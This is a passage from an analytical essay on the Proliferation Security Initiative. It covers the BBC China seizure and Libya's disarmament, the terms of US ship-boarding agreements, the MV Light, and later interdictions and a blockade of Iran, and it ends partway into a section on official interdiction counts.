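The footnote does not explain how the container got there. IAEA officials said the container had been on the same ship, according to *IAEA*, a 2004 Arms Control Association article on the gaps in Libya's account. If so, it took five months to complete the last two days of the voyage, perhaps because someone unloaded it elsewhere on the way. A Reuters report carried by Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper, instead treated the parts as a later shipment that Western intelligence had failed to notice. An expert familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the parts came from Turkey by way of Dubai.

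Tahir told the Malaysian police about two other consignments. He said that aluminium castings and a dynamo from a Turkish supplier had travelled on the BBC China with the seized containers, and that nobody had stopped them. He also claimed that two weeks after the seizure he had sent electrical cabinets and voltage regulators from another Turkish supplier through Dubai to Libya, and that they had arrived without trouble. His claims need better support, because he was a suspect and the police used his story to cast doubt on the Taranto operation at a time when Malaysia resented the attention it was getting. But they fit Salisbury's account of the unloading. If officials asked the captain for particular container numbers, they took what their informants had told them about and left the rest of the cargo.

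*PSI Lacks Sweet Libya Skills* (Kerr, 2005) points out that officials who praised the operation in public did not mention the missing container. That container shows how much the operation depended on advance knowledge. It also suggests that Libya's change of policy did more to end the trade than the seizure did. A full set of supporting equipment for the 10,000 centrifuges was waiting in another African country, apparently for shipment to Libya, and the IAEA found that the suppliers held it back because Libya had changed course. Some other parts that Libya had ordered never turned up, and American officials did not know whether Khan's suppliers had cheated the Libyans, taken the goods back or sold them to someone else.

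### Who stopped the ship

Condoleezza Rice, then Bush's national security adviser, said in February 2004 that the PSI had "already proven its worth by stopping a shipment of centrifuge parts". That July, Bolton referred to "our action through the Proliferation Security Initiative". In late May 2005 Rice, by then secretary of state, again called the seizure a very important success for the PSI, though she wrongly said the cargo had come from North Korea.

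A few days later, in a speech for the PSI's second anniversary, she was more careful and said only that it had provided the "framework for action". Her spokesman, Richard Boucher, told reporters that other efforts against Libya and Khan had contributed to finding and stopping the shipment, and that the PSI had been at an early stage. The department therefore did not want to say that the seizure was "solely a matter" of the PSI.

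By then John Wolf, the former assistant secretary who called the operation "separate" from the PSI, had explained to Boese that it grew out of earlier work to track Khan's network. A foreign official who knew about the operation agreed, saying it was "carried out in the spirit of PSI, but it was not a PSI operation". In his memoirs, Tenet complained that Bolton had planned a press conference to present the seizure as a PSI success, when it had "almost nothing to do with that program".

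Tenet is not a neutral witness, because the CIA had spent years on Khan and had its own claim to the credit. Wolf is a better witness because he thought the PSI could be very important, so he had no obvious reason to belittle it.

The events before the seizure also support them. The CIA had been watching Khan's network for years and had to decide when to stop collecting information and start intercepting goods. Stopping the BBC China would warn Khan that someone had given him away. On 24 September 2003 Bush therefore asked Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, to meet Tenet. The next morning Tenet showed Musharraf blueprints that Khan had sold abroad. The ship reached Taranto about a week later. These preparations were part of an intelligence operation that very few people in Washington knew about, and Pakistan, the most important foreign government involved in them, has never endorsed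 the PSI.

The best witness for the view that the PSI mattered is Stephen Kappes, also from the CIA, who led the secret talks with Libya. Tobey quotes him as calling the PSI "the reason they were able to put that ship into harbor". His opinion deserves some weight because he had not helped to found the PSI and could have given all the credit to his own agency. But he does not say in that remark what Germany or Italy would have refused to do without the PSI. Germany had stopped weapons-related cargo before, and the Italians were searching a ship in their own port.

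Tobey thinks that the United States and its partners would "almost certainly" have stopped the BBC China without the PSI, but that the PSI made this easier because Germany and Italy had already committed themselves. Before 2003, he writes, American officials had too often tracked a shipment without being able to stop it because diplomacy was too slow. There was little time for diplomacy in the BBC China case. If German officials acted a day earlier because their government had agreed to the Statement of Interdiction Principles the month before, that could have made a difference.

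This is plausible, but much weaker than the claim Rice and Bolton made. Rademaker's broad definition of a PSI success does not help test it. The records of the calls to Berlin and Rome might show whether anyone mentioned the Statement. Without them, the best reading is that the CIA and MI6 found the cargo, the owner diverted the ship, and the PSI may have made two friendly governments a little quicker to help.

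Officials may also have been so keen to credit the PSI at first because it let them explain the seizure without talking about spies. At the end of December 2003 they were still protecting their sources inside Khan's network, and one official insisted to reporters that the parts had not come from Pakistan. The explanation persisted after officials no longer needed it, and *Who “Won” Libya?*, Jentleson and Whytock's study of why Libya disarmed, still called the seizure "the PSI interdiction" several months after Boese had published Wolf's denial.

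### Whether the seizure made Libya disarm

Bolton said in September 2004 that the seizure had played "a major, perhaps dispositive role" in Libya's decision. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that it had "sealed" the matter. Adam Ereli, a State Department spokesman, was less certain on the day the news came out. When reporters asked him whether the seizure had caused Libya's decision, he said one could argue so, but it was hard to reach a definite conclusion.

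The order of events rules out some of the simpler accounts. Most of the 2003 dates below come from Tobey, and the earlier ones from Jentleson and Whytock.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 1999 | Libya offers to end its WMD programmes in secret talks with American and British officials |
| 2000 | The Clinton administration suspends the talks, fearing leaks during the election campaign |
| August 2002 | Gaddafi gives a visiting British minister positive assurances about weapons |
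| 20–21 March 2003 | As the Iraq war begins, a British intelligence officer brings Tenet a Libyan offer to "clear the air" |
| April–May 2003 | Two meetings end without agreement on verification |
| August 2003 | Libya agrees to pay $2.7 billion to the families of the Lockerbie victims; another meeting on weapons makes no progress on verification |
| Early September 2003 | Gaddafi tells Kappes that he might accept "visits" by experts, but objects to inspections |
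| 3–4 October 2003 | Officials seize the cargo in Taranto |
| 7 October 2003 | A British officer confronts the Libyans with the evidence |
| 19–29 October 2003 | American and British experts make their first visit and find the Libyans evasive |
| Late November 2003 | Kappes and his British colleague present more evidence |
| 1–12 December 2003 | On a second visit, the Libyans admit to a nuclear weapons programme |
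| 13 December 2003 | American forces capture Saddam Hussein |
| 16–19 December 2003 | The three governments negotiate a statement, and Libya announces its decision |

Officials told both HeraldNet and Voice of America that the CIA and MI6 experts came after the seizure, and the Arms Control Association dates their two visits to October and early December. The Washington Times (2004) placed the first visit before the seizure, which would mean that the seizure could not have led Libya to let the experts in. The reporter may have been thinking of Kappes's meeting with Gaddafi in September 2003.

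#### What changed after Taranto

The argument that the seizure changed Libya's behavior rests mainly on timing. For six months the Libyans had talked about resolving suspicions over their weapons programs without letting anyone check what they said. Within about two weeks of the seizure, American and British experts were in the country.

A US commission that reviewed intelligence on weapons of mass destruction described, in the Libya chapter of its report, *Case Study*, how good intelligence led to talks with Libya, then to inspections and finally to Libya's renunciation of its weapons. Jentleson and Whytock quote the commission's finding that the seizure was "a critical factor in Tripoli's decision to open up its weapons programs". The dates best support a link between the seizure and this decision to open the programmes to scrutiny, which was a smaller step than giving them up.

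The seizure changed the talks because it gave the Americans and British evidence they could show the Libyans. They already knew a good deal about Libya's purchases, but much of it came from inside Khan's network, and revealing it could have exposed their sources. They could show the boxes from Taranto without explaining how they had found them. "They saw how much we knew about what they were doing," one official said afterwards.

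Keeping the seizure quiet also seems to have helped. Gaddafi's son Saif, who took part in the talks, later said this discretion had convinced his father that the Americans did not want to humiliate him. Saif had an interest in making his father look like a statesman, but his account fits Gaddafi's other behaviour. In October Gaddafi asked Kappes whether he could trust Bush, and throughout the negotiations the Libyans wanted assurances that the United States was after their weapons and not their government.

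But the Libyans did not confess in October, which suggests that the seizure had not settled the matter. The officials who met the experts on their first visit seemed not to know who the visitors were or on whose authority they had come. The team had to pack its bags and threaten to leave before it got even grudging answers, and it went home knowing that the Libyans were still hiding nuclear work. The Libyans made full admissions only in December, after Kappes and his British colleague had confronted them with more evidence. Tenet thought that the Libyans realised at about this time that they could not turn back. If he was right, the seizure was one of several occasions on which they learned that concealment would fail.

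Libyan officials told the British that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. That explanation was convenient, and SCOPE was still sending parts to Dubai in August 2003, five months after the Libyans had approached the British. But the container that arrived in March 2004 makes it a little easier to believe, because Libya had by then renounced the programme and had no use for the parts. A shipment at sea shows what a buyer ordered months earlier, which the buyer may no longer want.

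#### Sanctions

The main rival explanation is that Libya wanted to end its isolation. The United States imposed sanctions in 1986 and added more in 1992 and 1996. The United Nations imposed its own in 1992, after the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killed 270 people. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argued that decades of sanctions finally had an effect in the late 1990s, when Libya approached the Clinton administration.

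Libya started bargaining over its weapons well before 2003 and cared most about getting the sanctions lifted, as we would expect if sanctions drove its decision. Martin Indyk, who led the American side in 1999, says that at the first round of talks that May, Libya officially offered to end its WMD programmes. By October it had also offered to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and accept inspections under it. In London in December 2003, the Libyans tried to begin with the lifting of sanctions, and Robert Joseph, the leading American negotiator, had to bring them back to the subject of weapons. Kappes told Bush he thought the Libyans wanted foreign investment for their decrepit oil industry and access to Western universities.

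This makes it hard to argue that the seizure gave Libya the idea of disarming. But Libya's purchases give reason to doubt the 1999 offer. After making it, Libya imported its two L-2 test machines, acquired documents on nuclear weapon design and ordered 10,000 more centrifuges. Gaddafi may have been building up something to trade. He may equally have hoped to get a deal by giving up his old chemical weapons while keeping the centrifuges. Sanctions help explain why he wanted a deal, but are a weaker explanation of how much he was willing to give up.

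#### Lockerbie

The Lockerbie case accounts for much of the delay between 1999 and 2003. Relatives of the American victims insisted that Libya meet Washington's demands over the bombing before relations could improve, and both the Clinton and Bush administrations put those demands first. Both administrations also told the Libyans that their weapons would be the next obstacle. On this view, a deal on weapons should have followed soon after a settlement on Lockerbie, whether or not the ship was seized.

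Libya agreed to disarm four months after the August 2003 agreement on compensation. That settlement removed a reason for the Americans to wait, but it did not make Gaddafi accept inspections, which he was still resisting when he met Kappes in September.

#### Iraq

Bush and his vice-president, Dick Cheney, said the invasion of Iraq had frightened Gaddafi. Cheney often pointed out that Libya gave in days after the capture of Saddam Hussein. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, told The Washington Times that Gaddafi decided to "come clean" once Bush had made the dangers clear.

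Libya made its approach in March 2003, as the war was starting, which fits this explanation quite well. The later timing fits less well than Cheney claimed. The second expert visit finished on 12 December, the day before American soldiers found Saddam, and by then the Libyans had already admitted to their nuclear programme. His capture could have affected only the last few days, when the Libyans were haggling over how much to say in public. Joseph sensed that the capture weighed heavily on the Libyans in London, but Richard Armitage, then the deputy secretary of state, said that it "didn't have anything to do" with Libya's concessions.

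Fear of invasion also cannot explain the 1999 offer. It may have played some part in the assurances of August 2002, when Washington was already threatening Iraq, but the British had their own channel to Gaddafi by then. Miller reports in *How Gadhafi Lost His Groove* that they sent emissaries to discuss weapons with him that August and again in the autumn. Jentleson and Whytock conclude that force mattered but was probably not the most important factor. They also point out that the war in Iraq was tying down the American army by late 2003, which could have made an attack on Libya look less likely.

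#### Talks already under way

The most direct argument against the seizure's importance is that Libya was already moving towards inspections. In September Gaddafi had told Kappes that experts might come for "visits" and to work out the details with Musa Kusa, Libya's intelligence chief. A visit might well have taken place that autumn even if the BBC China had not been seized.

Even after the seizure, the Libyans tried to avoid revealing most of their nuclear work to the experts who visited in October. Without the seizure, they would have had more reason to think they could succeed. They might have handed over their chemical weapons and some missiles but kept the centrifuges in their boxes. The CIA could have produced other evidence, as it did in November, but perhaps only by putting its informants at greater risk.

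Sanctions and the talks therefore seem to explain why Libya was ready to bargain, and the Lockerbie settlement explains why it could do so in 2003. Iraq may have added some urgency. The seizure of five containers of aluminium parts probably brought the first visit forward and made it much harder for Libya to leave its enrichment programme out of the deal. That is a substantial effect, but well short of the decisive role Bolton had in mind.

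A discovery after Gaddafi's overthrow in 2011 is consistent with this. The new Libyan government found several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent that he had never declared. American and British experts had missed them in 2003 and 2004, and Tobey presumes that their intelligence agencies had not known about them either. Gaddafi gave up the centrifuges after the CIA showed him that it knew about them, but he kept at least some of the weapons that nobody had asked him about.

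## What boarding agreements permit, and what they leave out

The BBC China's owner diverted the ship, so nobody had to ask its flag state for permission to board. Without the diversion, American officials would have had to find someone with authority in a Caribbean government, share some of their intelligence and wait for an answer while the ship kept sailing. Boarding agreements are bilateral treaties that shorten this process by settling in advance whom to ask, how soon a reply is due and what a boarding party may do.

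The United States has signed eleven boarding agreements under the PSI. Liberia signed first, in February 2004, followed by Panama in May and the Marshall Islands in August. Croatia, Cyprus and Belize signed between June and August 2005. Malta signed in March 2007, and Mongolia, which is landlocked but registers foreign-owned ships, signed that October. The Bahamas followed in August 2008, Antigua and Barbuda in April 2010, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines in May 2010.

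In a question-and-answer sheet that Scoop published when the Bahamas signed, the State Department claimed that the first nine agreements, together with informal promises among other PSI states, covered a large portion of the world's cargo fleet. It also argued that signing would help a registry commercially by improving its reputation and attracting legitimate shipping companies. Liberia's registry was the second largest in 2004, and the country's Ministry of Information, in *Liberia, U.S. Sign Landmark Shiprider Agreement to Boost Maritime Security*, now calls it the largest.

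American officials modeled the boarding agreements on those used against drug smuggling, according to the U.S. State Department's *Ship Boarding Agreements*. With Panama, they extended an existing deal. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-Panama Supplementary Arrangement on U.S. Coast Guard Assistance* (2002) covered drug smuggling, and the U.S. State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Panama* (2004) added weapons cargo. As under the original deal, American law enforcement vessels working under the extended one must fly the Panamanian flag as well as their own.

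### From request to search

The agreements are similar, but their differences affect how useful they are. The U.S. State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004) covers nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, their delivery systems and "related materials", meaning goods of any type that are "related to and destined for use in" making or delivering such weapons. The shipment must also be going to or from a state or group that is seeking or trafficking in them, or is believed to be. A vacuum pump would therefore qualify if it were on its way to a secret enrichment plant, but not if it were on its way to a dairy.

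The U.S. State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with the Bahamas* (2008) instead covers goods that are listed in multilateral arrangements or on either country's control list and that "could be used" for such weapons. An officer can check a list more easily than a buyer's intentions, but this definition covers many more goods. A crate of AI accelerators (the chips that train and run AI models) would count under the Marshall Islands definition only if it was going to a weapons programme. Under the Bahamian one, a lawyer could argue that the chips qualify because they are on the American control list and can run simulations for weapons design, although the negotiators almost certainly did not have such a reading in mind in 2008.

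Neither agreement covers ordinary conventional arms. Missiles are harder to classify, because neither agreement defines "delivery system" and the same missile can often carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead.

A government that wants to board a ship gives the ship's name and position, its ports of origin and destination, and the basis for the suspicion. The U.S. State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Cyprus* (2005) requires "sufficiently reliable information". Liberia also expects an explanation with each request, according to MarineLink, a shipping news site. Washington must therefore tell a foreign ministry or a shipping registry some of what it knows. This is a drawback when the information comes from a spy, as it did with the BBC China. The Cyprus agreement includes a promise to protect classified material.

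The flag state first confirms that the ship is on its register. It can then search the ship itself, let the Americans do so, join them, or refuse without giving a reason. None of these agreements is therefore a standing permission to board. As soon as its agreement became public, the Liberian registry told the Taipei Times (2004) that American authorities would still have to contact it before boarding any vessel.

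The agreements differ most over what happens when the flag state doesn't answer. Liberia's silence counts as consent after two hours, according to the Arms Control Association, and Panama's agreement has the same rule. The Marshall Islands has four hours, but the period starts only when its officials acknowledge the request. Belize's rule is weaker still. The U.S. State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Belize* (2005) requires the Americans to contact Belize again and ask why it hasn't answered. They may board to check the ship's papers only if they can't reach anyone, and they may search the ship once they are satisfied that it is Belizean. The Bahamas agreed to confirm a ship's nationality within two hours, but its silence doesn't count as permission.

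| | Panama (2002, amended 2004) | Marshall Islands (2004) | Belize (2005) | Bahamas (2008) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to reply | Two hours from receipt | Four hours from acknowledgement | Two hours from acknowledgement, but may ask for more | Two hours on nationality; no fixed limit on permission |
| Effect of silence | Americans may board and search | Americans may board and search | Americans must ask again, then may check papers and search | None |
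| Jurisdiction over the flag state's ship and its cargo | Panama, unless it waives it | Marshall Islands, unless it waives it | Belize | Bahamas, unless it consents to American jurisdiction |
| Claims for loss | Under the boarding state's law | Under the boarding state's law; undue delay counts | Under the boarding state's law | As in Belize, plus "effective recourse" if the suspicion was unfounded |

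In these four cases, the later the agreement, the less the requesting country may do when the flag state does not reply. That may reflect harder bargaining by the later partners, although four agreements are too few to establish a trend. The Bahamas also wanted the US Coast Guard to do the boarding, and allowed the US Navy to do it only if Coast Guard officers were not readily available and Bahamian officials approved. By February 2011, two and a half years after the signing, the Bahamian agreement was still not in force.

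### Why boarding is not seizure

Under the US agreement with the Marshall Islands, permission to search a ship does not include permission to detain it or its cargo, even if the boarding party finds centrifuge parts. The flag state must authorise detention separately, and that authorisation lasts only until it sends instructions. If the flag state has not replied after four hours, the Americans may inspect the ship's documents, question people and search, but the lack of a reply does not authorise detention. If they found nuclear equipment, they would presumably hold the ship while they tried again to reach the flag state, but the agreement wouldn't clearly entitle them to.

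The flag state decides what happens to the cargo. It may seize the goods and prosecute under its own law, or waive jurisdiction and let the Americans apply their own. Under the Panamanian arrangement, the other side gains no jurisdiction if the flag state fails to waive it. If the flag state orders the ship's release, the Americans must let it go, whatever they found on board.

The flag state also needs a law under which it can confiscate the cargo. If a small registry state has never made it a crime to carry unlicensed dual-use goods between two foreign countries, its courts may have no grounds for confiscating them. The agreements do not create such a crime, so they rely on the flag state already having one or handing the case to a country that does.

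The Marshall Islands, Belize, Cyprus and Bahamas agreements let a boarding party use force only to protect people or when someone obstructs the officers, and only as much as is reasonably necessary. Anyone who suffers a loss can make a claim, usually under the law of the state that did the boarding. A shipowner whose vessel was delayed three days by a mistaken tip would probably have to pursue the United States under American law. The Bahamas got the best terms, because its agreement obliges the requesting state to provide a remedy when the grounds for a search prove unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it.

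The Marshall Islands, Belize, Cyprus and Bahamas agreements also exclude ships on bareboat charter to a company in a state outside the agreement. In a bareboat charter, the customer takes the ship without a crew and runs it as if they owned it, often registering it temporarily in another country. The exclusion avoids a conflict between two registries, but a smuggler could use it. A smuggler could also re-register the ship in a country that has no agreement. Governments can also leave the agreements, with ninety days' notice in Cyprus's case, six months' in Panama's and a year's in Belize's.

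The rights in these agreements apply only between the partner and the United States. If a French frigate meets a Panamanian ship, France has no right to a reply to a boarding request within two hours unless Panama has extended the terms to France, as the 2004 amendment allows. The agreements are formally reciprocal, so the Marshall Islands could ask to search American ships, though it has only its national police to carry out the search.

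### One container in four places

Suppose American intelligence officers learn that a container listed as textile machinery holds carbon fibre for centrifuge rotors, and that the buyer is a front company for a weapons programme. Their options depend on how the container is travelling.

If the carbon fibre is on a Liberian-flagged ship in the middle of the ocean, the Americans call the registry, which a private company runs from Virginia. They identify the ship and explain their suspicion. If Liberia agrees, or does not reply within two hours, they may board. They may not be able to reach the container, because large ships stack containers many layers deep. They would then need Liberia's help, or the owner's, to bring the ship into a port with cranes. If they find the carbon fibre, Liberia decides whether to seize it, let the Americans seize it, or release it.

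None of this applies to a Chinese-flagged ship. China has neither signed a boarding agreement nor endorsed the Statement of Interdiction Principles, so American officials would have to ask Beijing for permission to board. Beijing would have no obligation to agree and no deadline to reply, and the officials could not treat silence as consent. Beijing also has reason to be wary of such requests. In 1993 American officials were sure that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, China allowed a search in the Saudi port of Dammam. The inspectors found no such chemicals, and the United States refused to apologise.

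If either ship calls at a port in a cooperating country, its flag matters much less. Customs officers can open the container under their country's law, without a boarding agreement. They can keep the carbon fibre if its export or transit needed a licence that the shipper didn't have, or if the false description is itself an offence. In a country that controls exports but not goods in transit, they may have to send it on.

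The ship-boarding provisions do not cover the container if it travels on a cargo aircraft. Panama's arrangement does cover aircraft, because drug smugglers use them, but it forbids force against civil aircraft in flight. Officials would have to persuade a country on the route to refuse overflight or order the plane to land. This might be impossible for a flight from China to Iran, since the plane could cross only Pakistan on the way, and Pakistan has not endorsed the Statement either.

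A boarding agreement helps most when the ship flies a partner's flag, will not stop in a friendly port, and carries something that officers can find at sea. Many suspect shipments do not meet all three conditions.

### The MV Light

On 26 May 2011 an American destroyer, the McCampbell, intercepted the MV Light in international waters south of Shanghai. The ship flew Belize's flag, but its owners and crew were North Korean. American officials suspected that it was carrying missile technology to Myanmar. Belize quickly consented to a boarding, according to a commentary by RSIS (2011), a school of international studies in Singapore. The Americans asked four times to board, and each time the crew refused, claiming to carry an industrial cargo. The master told them that it was a North Korean ship, according to a Pentagon spokesman quoted in *US intercepted N Korea ship over arms* (2011). The destroyer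 followed the MV Light until 29 May, when the cargo ship turned back towards North Korea.

The crew's refusal should have had little legal effect, because boarding depends on the flag state's permission and the Belize agreement allows reasonable force against people who obstruct a search. The master's claim about nationality was an equally weak objection. If it was false, Belize's consent still applied. If the ship used both flags for convenience, the Law of the Sea Convention would let other states treat it as stateless, and a warship could then board it under the right of visit.

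The cargo was a bigger legal difficulty. The Christian Science Monitor's *North Korean ship thwarted on way to Burma (Myanmar)* reported that it was unclear whether the weapons on board were nuclear or conventional. Gary Samore, President Obama's adviser on weapons of mass destruction, spoke of "small arms or missile technology" in an interview with VOA (2011). The Belize agreement does not cover small arms, and it may or may not cover missile technology. But the Americans probably had enough authority to board, because Belize could allow a search on other grounds and the Security Council had banned all North Korean arms exports two years earlier.

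Samore confirmed that the United States chose not to force a boarding. North Korea had said that it would treat a boarding as an act of war, the crew might have fought, and the search might have found only fertiliser, repeating the embarrassment of the Yinhe. Even when an agreement removes a legal obstacle, a government may still be unwilling to board a hostile ship.

Diplomacy may have done more to turn the ship around. Samore said that American officials had talked directly to North Korea and to every country in South-East Asia, including Myanmar, and urged them to inspect the ship if it came into port. The MV Light therefore faced a search on arrival, whatever happened at sea. The destroyer made that threat more believable, but any warship may follow a merchant ship on the high seas without the flag state's consent, so Belize's agreement probably contributed less than it seems. Because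 nobody searched the ship, nobody outside North Korea can be sure what it would have delivered.

### What treaties and the Security Council add

The 2005 protocol on crimes against shipping, known as the SUA Protocol, partly fills the gap in criminal law. Its text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Protocol to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (2005), makes it an offence to knowingly carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by sea. It also covers equipment that contributes significantly to such weapons, but only if the person carrying it intends it for that use. The crew of the BBC China would have had a good defence, because the ship's manifest listed the cargo as used machine parts.

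The protocol's boarding rules are much like those in the American agreements. A state that wants to board a ship must ask the flag state. The flag state may refuse, and it keeps jurisdiction over the ship and its cargo. When it joins, a state may declare that others can board its ships if it doesn't answer a request within four hours, or that they can board without asking each time. These declarations would give many navies the access that the American agreements give to one navy, but only to the ships of states that make them.

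The Security Council could authorize boardings without the flag state's consent, but Resolution 1540 does not, and China insisted on removing the word "interdict" from its text. The resolution still helps after a boarding, because a flag state that has complied with it is more likely to have a law that lets it confiscate what the boarding party finds.

The North Korea resolutions went further but still relied on the flag state's consent. Resolution 1874, adopted in June 2009, lets states inspect suspect ships on the high seas if the flag state agrees, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Navy Turns Back North Korean Ship* explains. A flag state that refuses must direct the ship to a convenient port for inspection, and states that find banned goods must seize and dispose of them. The duty to seize gives states a legal ground for keeping such goods, which Spain and the United States lacked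 for the missiles in the So San case. In September 2017 an American draft would have let navies use "all necessary measures" to inspect certain ships, but the Council dropped this from the resolution it adopted. Under the final text, uncooperative ships could instead lose their registration.

The Council has authorised boarding without consent in other cases. In 2016 it let states search ships off Libya for illegal arms after a good-faith effort to get the flag state's permission. The weaker North Korean rules therefore reflect what China and Russia would accept, not a limit on the Council's powers.

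Iran is a harder case because governments disagree about whether the Security Council's resolutions are still in force. Resolution 1929 of 2010 called on states to inspect suspect Iranian cargo, again with flag-state consent on the high seas. It also authorised and required them to seize and dispose of banned items, for example by destroying them. The 2015 nuclear agreement ended these measures but allowed a party to bring them back. Britain, France and Germany began that process in August 2025, and they and the United States hold that the resolutions returned in late September. Iran, Russia and China say the resolutions did not return, because the three European governments had failed to keep their own side of the agreement and so lost the right to use the procedure. A navy that relies on Resolution 1929 is therefore relying on a legal authority that two permanent members of the Council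 say is no longer in force.

### The raid off Sri Lanka

In November 2025, American special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean that was sailing from China to Iran and seized dual-use goods meant for companies that buy for Iran's missile programme, according to *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China* (Faucon and Seligman, 2025). The cargo was later destroyed. Geo News' *US forces raided ship headed to Iran from China in Indian Ocean* adds that the forces boarded the ship several hundred miles off Sri Lanka and later let it continue. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Intercepts Ship Carrying Chinese Missile Components to Iran* (2025) describes the goods as spectrometers and gyroscopes, which can make missiles more accurate.

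None of these reports gives a legal ground for the raid. Officials did not disclose the ship's name, flag or owners, according to the military news site SOFREP, and without knowing the flag, outsiders cannot judge whether the boarding was lawful. The flag state may have consented in private, perhaps under one of the eleven agreements. The Maritime Executive guessed that the ship was the Honestar, which has had many previous names. Such a ship might have been falsely registered, and the Americans could then have treated it as stateless. If the ship had a valid flag and the flag state had not consented, the raid was a plain breach of the freedom of the high seas. American sanctions would not have excused it, because one country's sanctions do not bind another country's ships there.

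Even if the boarding was lawful, that would not by itself give the Americans the right to destroy the cargo. One official said the components were useful for conventional weapons, which puts them near or beyond the limits of what the boarding agreements cover. Those agreements also let the flag state decide what happens to the cargo, unless it gives up jurisdiction. Resolution 1929 would be a better legal basis if it is in force and bans these items. The raid's legality may therefore depend on whether the Iran resolutions are back in force, which is disputed, and on the ship's flag state, which officials have not named.

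### The Touska and the blockade

The American government was much more open about the Touska, because by then it was claiming the rights of a state at war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the United States later blockaded Iranian ports. On 19 April, eleven days into a ceasefire, American forces stopped the Touska, an Iranian-flagged container ship, in the Gulf of Oman. It had come from two Chinese ports by way of Malaysia. CNA's *What we know about the Touska* cites American commanders as saying that the crew ignored warnings for six hours. The destroyer Spruance told the crew to leave the engine room and fired at it with its five-inch gun. Marines then came down ropes from a helicopter and took control of the ship.

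An American naval advisory, quoted in Reuters' *Seized Iranian ship Touska likely carrying equipment deemed dual-use by US*, said that vessels suspected of heading for Iran would be subject to the "belligerent right to visit and search". Under this right, a country at war may stop neutral merchant ships, search them for contraband (goods useful to the enemy) and seize what it finds. It may also blockade the enemy's ports, provided it announces the blockade, enforces it against all countries' ships and lets relief supplies through. It may capture ships that try to get past and attack those that resist. None of this requires the flag state's consent. American commanders listed metals, pipes and electronic components among the dual-use goods they might seize, a far wider range than any of the boarding agreements covers in peacetime.

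The Touska was an enemy merchant ship, which a belligerent may capture without finding contraband, so the United States did not really need visit and search to take it. The crew's refusal also had far more serious legal consequences than the MV Light's, because the law of war allows a belligerent to fire on a merchant ship that resists capture.

Iran called the seizure "armed piracy" and a breach of the ceasefire, and China expressed concern about the "forced interception". In October the head of Iran's state shipping line said Iran would take the case to international courts. He said the Touska was carrying medicines, including some for dialysis patients, and called the seizure a war crime and any naval blockade illegal, according to Xinhua's *Iran to pursue U.S. seizure of commercial ship during truce* (2026).

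His last claim goes too far. The UN Charter lists blockade among the measures the Security Council may order, and the law of naval warfare has rules for it because states at war may use it. The ceasefire is a better objection. Traditionally, a blockade can continue through a truce unless the terms end it, but some lawyers think that enforcing one by gunfire is the kind of hostile act a ceasefire suspends. If the Touska did carry medicines, the Americans should have let them through after inspection, but the rest of the cargo would not have been immune. Nobody has published a full list of what was on board.

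The deeper objection is that the war itself was unlawful. Without Security Council approval, a blockade is lawful only if the blockading state is acting in self-defence, and the United States and Israel struck first. If that attack was unlawful, so was the blockade, even if the navy behaved correctly at sea. An international court might agree with Iran, but Iran would first need to find one with jurisdiction over the United States.

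The blockade extended beyond Iran's coast and to other countries' ships. By June it had reached the Indian Ocean, where American forces boarded a sanctioned tanker, according to Schuler's *U.S. Boards Sanctioned Tanker as Iran Maritime Blockade Expands Into Indian Ocean* (2026). In August a helicopter fired two missiles into the engine room of the Vela Nova, a cargo ship bound for an Iranian port, according to Xinhua's *U.S. forces disable ship accused of breaching Iran blockade* (2026). On 26 November American forces disabled a Chinese-owned bulk carrier registered in Palau. The Maritime Executive's *US Disables Chinese-Owned Bulker Running the Iran Blockade* (2026) reports that it was the sixth ship they had disabled since the blockade resumed, and that they had turned back 158 others. At least one tanker still seems to have evaded the blockade.

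### Freedom of navigation

The boarding agreements give little support to the fear, held by China, Indonesia and other objectors, that the PSI would erode the freedom of ships to sail the high seas without interference. That freedom belongs to the flag state, which can give up part of it, and the agreements let each partner refuse any boarding request. Even when Belize consented to a boarding, the Americans did not carry it out.

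The objectors could answer that consent from a weak government means little. Liberia signed six months after its civil war ended, when its transitional government depended on American help. Shipping analysts told the Taipei Times that the US Navy had already been stopping and searching ships at will. If that was true, the agreement mostly gave an existing practice a legal basis. But unequal bargaining is common in treaties and does not make them void, and Belize and the Bahamas managed to get terms less favorable to the United States than those Panama had accepted.

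Joel Doolin hoped that such agreements would gradually become customary law, an outcome similar to the one the objectors feared. That, too, looks unlikely. States create custom by acting as if the law requires something, and a government that signs a treaty to get permission is acting as if it would otherwise lack it. The Belize, Marshall Islands and Bahamas agreements also include a clause that protects each side's position on international law.

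The objectors have a stronger case in coastal waters. The boarding agreements deal mainly with international waters, so they do not settle the dispute over innocent passage.

The raid off Sri Lanka may also support them. If the Americans boarded without consent, they did what China had warned of in 2003, though no report connects the raid with the PSI. The interference in 2026 was far greater and was carried out under the law of war. The Vela Nova was flying the flag of Panama, which has endorsed the Statement and has a boarding agreement with Washington that calls for a reply to requests within two hours and the use of minimum force. American commanders cited the blockade to justify firing on the ship, and they did not need Panama's permission to enforce it.

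## Whether the PSI has stopped shipments that would otherwise have arrived

To judge the PSI by its results, we would need to know how many shipments failed to arrive because of it. A navy with the right to board a ship may not know which ship to board, and it may stop cargoes that it would have stopped under older arrangements. In the PSI's early years, American officials responded to this question by citing the total number of shipments stopped.

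### The official counts

The Congressional Research Service found three publicly available figures, all from 2005 and 2006. Two came from Robert Joseph, by then under-secretary of state for arms control.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Condoleezza Rice | The PSI's second anniversary, May 2005 | 11 interdictions | The previous nine months |
| Robert Joseph | 23 June 2006 | Partners worked together on "roughly two dozen separate occasions" to prevent transfers | April 2005 to April 2006 |
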